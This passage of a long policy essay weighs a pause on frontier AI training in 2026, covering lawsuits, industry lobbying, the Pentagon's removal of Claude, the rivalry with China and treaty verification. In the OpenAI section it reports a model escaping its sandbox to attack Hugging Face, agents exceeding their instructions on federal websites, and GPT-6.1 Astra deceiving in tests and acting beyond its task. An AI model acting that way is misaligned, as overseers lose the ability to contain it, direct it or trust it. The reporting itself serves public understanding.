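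The consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued for the opposite reason on November 12, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

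A court order is one of the few ways to stop training without 60 senators or a willing president. The plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge that a consumer law written for ordinary business applies to a national research effort. If they won, the companies would appeal and would surely ask to continue their work in the meantime. The suit may affect what executives say in public more than it affects training, because each warning they give about the dangers of AI can now be used as evidence against their company.

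### What the industry's election money bought

The best-known industry fund in the 2026 elections was Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. When the group launched in August 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that it had more than $100 million in commitments. The group favored light federal rules and opposed candidates who supported stricter ones.

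The industry spent money on both sides. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. Pratt & Whitney and General Electric had also lobbied against each other, over the F-35's second engine, but they were competing for the same orders, while Anthropic and OpenAI's president were funding different positions on how the government should treat the whole industry.

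Ruddock found that the side with more money gained little from it in the midterms. Money from AI companies may even have hurt some candidates, since opponents could connect it to an unpopular project nearby.

These results probably understate how much influence the money can have. Opponents of a pause need only keep 41 senators from supporting it, and a senator who has seen the industry spend heavily in another state may avoid the subject even if the industry has spent nothing in their own race. The industry could also afford to spend far more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $100 million every 70 minutes in 2026.

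### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI restrained itself several times in 2026 without any law requiring it to. In July it halted the development of its models after one of them carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Heath's (2026) *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* reports that the model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during testing, and that OpenAI moved resources to safety work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave a second reason for the halt, which was that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework.

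On September 25 OpenAI stopped training again, after its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, they found public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

Three days later the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to introduce in October. The model had shown high levels of deception in tests and tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

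| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What continued or followed |
|---|---|---|
| July | Frontier training | More safety work; training resumed before late September |
| September 25 | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models | Release of another model on September 29 |
| September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Research on the same base model; release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

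The model OpenAI released on September 29 was itself rated "critical" for cybersecurity, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026). A pause in training does not prevent a company from selling what it has already trained. The release may have made the pause easier to afford.

OpenAI also kept GPT-6.1 Astra's base model. Developers build a base model first, at great expense, and then train it further to follow instructions and perform tasks. Davis (2026) says in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a note on the Wall Street Journal's report, that the company planned to use the same base model for further research while it investigated the failures. Keeping it made a revival possible, as keeping the B-1's prototypes had, but OpenAI needed much less time than Rockwell. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November,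 at most nine weeks after the company shelved its predecessor, so customers waited only about a month longer than planned for a new Astra.

The episode is good evidence that a frontier company can give up a planned release when its own tests go badly. OpenAI gave up a product it had described as state of the art in fields from software engineering to science, even though Anthropic was ahead. The episode is weaker evidence that a company could hold back for long. A deceptive model that ignores its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to fix it first. A harder case would be a model that behaved well and sold well but was too capable for anyone to control safely.

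Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. No outside body had to approve the original release or the successor. If OpenAI had reached the opposite conclusion from the same tests, the model would probably have gone on sale in October.

### Leicht's case against a pause coalition

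Soon after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill, Leicht addressed people who already take catastrophic risk seriously and argued that even they should oppose a pause.

He starts from the view that AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Progress depends on enormous data centers, so governments can see who is doing it. Several private companies compete at the frontier, which limits the power of each. Democracies control most of the supply chain. A pause would interrupt this arrangement, and whatever replaced it might be worse.

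Support for a pause in Congress comes mostly from the left of one party and the populist right of the other. Leicht doubts that this coalition can reach 60 senators, and notes that earlier ideas shared by Sanders and Hawley, such as a cap on credit card interest, made no progress. Moderates may also find it useful to condemn a pause, because it lets them present their own proposals as friendly to growth.

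The main argument is about what would happen if the coalition succeeded. It would have to include people worried about jobs, the environment and corporate power, and nearly all of these groups are larger than the one worried about catastrophe. When the negotiators had to give something up, they would probably drop what the safety advocates wanted most. The resulting law might restrict data centers or the use of AI at work but not the companies' internal research. The bill's sponsors would also want a victory before the presidential primaries, and a treaty takes much longer than a domestic law, so Congress would pass the American pause first and leave the international part for later. Leicht considers this the worst outcome because chips, money and researchers could move abroad, out of reach of American law.

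The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill fits Leicht's prediction fairly well. It restricted data center construction, a source of voter anger, but did not stop training in existing data centers. It relied on American export controls instead of a treaty to cover the rest of the world. Later proposals fit less well. The SAFE AI draft directly addresses capability growth and evaluators inside the companies, the details Leicht expected a coalition to trade away. But it is only a draft, and any such trading would come later.

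Barnett and Scher, who advocate a halt, also doubt that an American pause alone would last, but they value it as a signal. Other advocates put an international agreement first. A July proposal described in Axios' *First look* (2026) recommended a deal among all major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. It would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Such a plan would avoid the law Leicht fears only if its supporters would turn down domestic legislation while they waited for a treaty.

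Another reply is that radical proposals make moderate ones easier to pass. Leicht answered that this works only when a moderate group shares the radicals' goals, and he could see no such group. That was a reasonable description in the spring, but there are now people who want a slower pace without a pause. By December the heads of the leading companies had endorsed a slowdown, and legislators had three serious proposals for blocking dangerous models. The Sanders bill may deserve little credit for this, since the summer's cyberattacks and runaway agents are a more obvious cause.

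Leicht's own program would begin with transparency, safety reports and whistleblower protection, then add independent auditors, and then narrow laws to fix whatever problems the auditors found. He argues that nobody knows enough about the future of AI to justify a single decisive step. Barnett draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and a government that waits for clear evidence may lose the ability to act.

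### Which obstacles could be undone

In an August 2026 analysis, Barnett examines which developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later decided to. He rates each one by how easily a government could reverse it.

| Development | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|
| Political influence of AI companies | Reversible |
| Countries refuse international inspection | Reversible |
| Society comes to depend on AI, or the public supports its continued development | Difficult to reverse |
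| Chips spread too widely to track | Difficult to reverse |
| Better methods reduce the computing that training needs | Almost impossible to reverse |
| A company trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible to reverse |

These are the judgments of a researcher who favors a global halt, and they are not based on any calculation. The rating for company influence may surprise readers who have followed the lobbying. Barnett expects the companies to grow richer and to fight restraint, possibly using their own AI systems to persuade the public. In one case Barnett cites, an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. But this influence can fade. Voters can elect candidates hostile to the industry despite its spending, as they did in November, and a company that loses its investors can no longer pay its lobbyists. Boehner's position as Speaker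 did not save the F-35's second engine once enough members had reasons to vote against it.

Dependence is harder to undo because it can persist without anyone campaigning for it. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces reorganize their work around AI, they will have practical reasons to resist losing it, whatever they think of the companies. Barnett also expects the two obstacles to strengthen each other, because companies can encourage people to rely on their products, and those who do are more likely to take the companies' side.

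A pause that leaves existing models running would avoid most of that resistance, which is why Barnett recommends allowing inference. Users would lose only the improvements they expected. If merely running a model became too dangerous, a government would have to take a service away from people who had come to need it. Barnett adds that deleting the model would not be enough, since training leaves copies on many machines and no one can yet prove to another country that all the copies are gone.

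Barnett's immediate recommendations are much milder than a halt. They include tracking AI chips, requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities, and possibly placing permanent inspectors in AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Amodei also wants resident evaluators, and Leicht wants reporting and independent audits, although both men oppose a pause. A law limited to these measures would have a better chance of reaching 60 votes than any of the moratoria. It would allow training to continue, but a later government that wanted to stop training would know where the chips were and what the companies were building.

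## Military use of AI and rivalry with China

Institutions that depend on AI will resist losing it, and Congress listens to the armed forces more than to most other such institutions. The Marines helped save the Osprey by telling Congress for years that no other aircraft would meet their needs. In 2026 the American military used a commercial AI model in a war, then replaced it with competing models in a little over seven months.

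### Claude in the Iran war

The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in connection with military operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Claude also ran inside the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that sorts intelligence and helps officers select targets.

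The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and Anthropic's products were used in those operations. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that on March 17 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, discussed how long it would take to start replacing Anthropic's products.

Claude's contribution is much less certain. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June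 that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

### The Pentagon removes Claude

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

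Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he might declare it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

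Anthropic refused, and on February 27, the day before the war began, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic in classified systems, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). OpenAI later had to amend the agreement, and Sam Altman admitted that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy."

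Some civilian agencies dropped Claude almost at once. The government's personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The military needed much longer:

| Date in 2026 | Timetable for the military |
|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump allows six months |
| Early March | Pentagon orders removal within 180 days, or by about September 1 |
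| March 17 | Stanley expects to need more than a month just to start the switch |
| September 10 | About 90 percent complete, with the rest due by the end of the month |
| October 5 | BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |

The work ran late because Claude was built into several systems, according to a Korean account of the BBC's story (정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The September figure came from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who also told reporters that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Neither man is neutral, since Michael wrote the memo that justified the ban and Palantir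 sells Maven.

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached different results. On August 27 Lin ruled that he had misused one of them to retaliate against Anthropic for its criticism. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban, but noted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The federal appeals court in Washington, which considered the other law, declined in April to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI in wartime, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation, two to one. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and the case was still open in November.

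The appeals court's deference would help whichever side the executive branch took in a dispute over a pause. If a secretary of defense told judges that a pause endangered military operations, the judges would probably hesitate to disagree, unless Congress had clearly ordered the pause.

### Present models or newer ones

A pause on training would not take away the models the military already has. The appeals court's majority worried about losing a model already in use, with "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. But Lin found it undisputed that Claude does not change after the military installs it and that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down from outside. An installed model should therefore keep working equally well throughout a pause.

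The military also seems able to gain a lot more from existing models. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, where staff could not build AI agents or connect the Pentagon's chatbot platform to their email. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but better access to current models would solve that official's problem without training new ones.

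New models also bring work and risk. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao described AI as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A commander might reasonably prefer a model whose mistakes are familiar over a stronger new one.

Still, Michael wants newer models. He called the Pentagon's past reliance on a single model a mistake, partly because its maker might have fallen behind the frontier and left troops with an inferior model. His concern is about relative quality. An American unit with a 2026 model might eventually face an opponent with a 2028 model if only American companies stopped training, but not if every country did.

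The need is probably most urgent in computer security, where a stronger model can find flaws that an older one misses. In April, news reports cited in Lin's order said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model even though the Pentagon had just declared the company a risk.

Congress could exempt the training of military AI models from a pause, but the exemption would be hard to keep narrow. The Pentagon mostly uses versions of models that companies build for general use, so an exemption would either let those companies keep training such models or require the Pentagon to pay for training that private investors now finance.

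Frontier AI has an important military customer but no sponsor like the Marine Corps. The Marines refused to consider a substitute for the Osprey, while the Pentagon replaced Claude over contract terms. Pentagon money also matters far less to AI companies than to weapons contractors. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.2 percent of the company's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The Pentagon could do more to obstruct a pause by testifying against it than through its contracts. Opponents in the Senate need only 41 votes to block a bill, and a defense secretary who warned that American troops would face better AI than their own could probably supply several.

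### How far behind China is

That warning is an argument about a rival, like those made in the debates over the B-1 and the F-22. For AI, the argument's strength depends on how far behind Chinese developers are, whether they would continue during an American pause, and how much a lead is worth.

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, but Chinese models led among those that anyone can download. Amazon released a downloadable model, Ergo, in December as an American alternative, and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Comparisons of public models can understate the American lead because the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released, though Chinese companies may be holding some back as well.

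Scher and colleagues guessed in late 2025 that American developers were six months ahead of Chinese developers. If that is the gap and Chinese developers keep their present pace, a three-month American pause would halve the lead and a six-month pause would end it. A year-long pause would leave China six months ahead.

That calculation may overstate how fast China could move once it had caught up. On September 8, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one. It is common among AI developers and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

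Distillation helps a follower catch up but is much less useful for passing the leader. If American companies stopped producing better models, Chinese companies could keep copying the existing ones, but after catching up they would have to make further progress mostly on their own. If they moved at half their former speed from then on, a year's pause would leave the Chinese companies three months ahead instead of six.

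How much they would slow down depends on how important distillation has been. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Officials who stress distillation to justify restrictions on China also weaken, perhaps unintentionally, the claim that China would race ahead if America stopped.

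### Moving abroad

In an essay against a pause, Leicht warns that chips, money and researchers would leave a country that paused alone. Investors can buy shares in foreign companies within days, and a few hundred researchers could take a great deal of knowledge abroad. Unlike engineers on a delayed aircraft, these researchers would have no similar American project to join.

Moving the computers would be harder but possible, since a large training run needs only a few suitable sites. The much larger network of data centers that serves customers could stay in the United States.

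Congress could close part of this route by forbidding American companies to train large models anywhere and by tightening the existing controls on chip exports. A company that wanted to leave would then have to move its ownership and management as well as its training runs, and it might lose access to American chips. These measures would do less to stop researchers from resigning and joining a foreign developer. A short pause with a known end date would give them less reason to move their families abroad than an indefinite one would, though they might doubt that the date would hold.

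The employees' letter of July suggests that not everyone in the industry would want to escape, but a foreign laboratory would need to recruit only a small number of those who did.

### Feared leads that proved false

Americans have overestimated rivals before. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on arms races and AI, describes how scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they believed they were racing Hitler for an atomic bomb. Germany had decided against a full bomb program in June 1942, six months before the project achieved its first chain reaction.

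In the mid-1950s, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers. The United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers. The Soviets had about 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and never built more than 93.

The "missile gap" followed in November 1957, when a government panel warned that the United States was falling behind in intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite a month earlier. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles by 1961 at the latest, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. In June 1961 a secret new estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, compared with about forty for the United States.

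The essay calls it plausible that the American reaction brought these missiles forward by about five years. It also mentions cases where American officials underestimated a rival. They thought the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. In 2009 Robert Gates and Admiral Mike Mullen underestimated how soon China would have a stealth fighter. The essay is a search for mistaken races, so it cannot show how often such fears are wrong.

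The missile gap is a weak parallel for the present gap in AI, because Washington could not test Soviet missiles, while anyone can download and test many Chinese models. It is a better parallel for judging what China would do next. The Soviet Union could have built many more missiles in those years but chose not to. American analysts had mistaken its ability for its intention, and they took more than three and a half years to find out. If the American lead in AI is six months, a government that misjudged Beijing's intentions could lose the lead, or race for no reason, long before it discovered the mistake.

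The value of a lead is also in dispute. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even if one country first built AI that could match people at most valuable tasks, it could not safely destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, because it could never rehearse the attack and the rival could use decoys or move its missiles. If he is right, falling behind for a year would not leave the United States defenseless, though it could still hurt American companies and computer security. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so an imaginary breakthrough could be as dangerous as a real one.

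### Verification, talks and the Manchester Compact

The most direct answer to the argument that a rival won't stop is to have China stop too and to verify that it has. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which would monitor clusters of chips, is one plan for doing this.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI. Inspectors can recognize a missile factory, but military and civilian AI may run on the same chips in the same building. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to see military and commercial secrets that neither government wants to reveal. A ban on all large training runs would avoid part of this problem, because inspectors would need to know only how much computing a run used, not what it was for. But they would still have to work inside data centers that hold such secrets.

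Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies that would agree on ways to make military AI recognizable, such as watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to keep access to government customers. The plan looks easier to negotiate than a treaty and could reduce the danger of miscalculation. However, training would continue, so the plan would not answer the objection to a pause.

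Verification would also have to address Kreps's concern that the most dangerous time may be the long period before very powerful AI arrives, when governments cannot tell how close their rivals are. A pause would lengthen that period. Miles Brundage considers the race itself more dangerous, because competitors neglect safety to stay ahead. A pause with inspections could meet both concerns, since work would slow and each government would know more about its rivals' progress.

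American and Chinese officials discussed AI distillation in July, and the Chinese side reportedly defended it as a standard technique. That disagreement was over a commercial practice, and a pause would require much more trust between the two governments. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, assumed that the United States would cheat, and then ran the largest biological weapons program in history. The United States had given up its program. The convention had no inspectors who could have corrected the Soviet mistake, though inspectors might not have stopped a government determined to cheat.

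Britain has proposed a more modest agreement. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

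Disclosure could give Washington and Beijing information that Americans lacked in 1957. But the announced topics do not include a limit on training, so a country could comply fully with the compact and still build stronger models. The G20 also works by consensus and cannot enforce its agreements, so either government could weaken the text beforehand or ignore it later.
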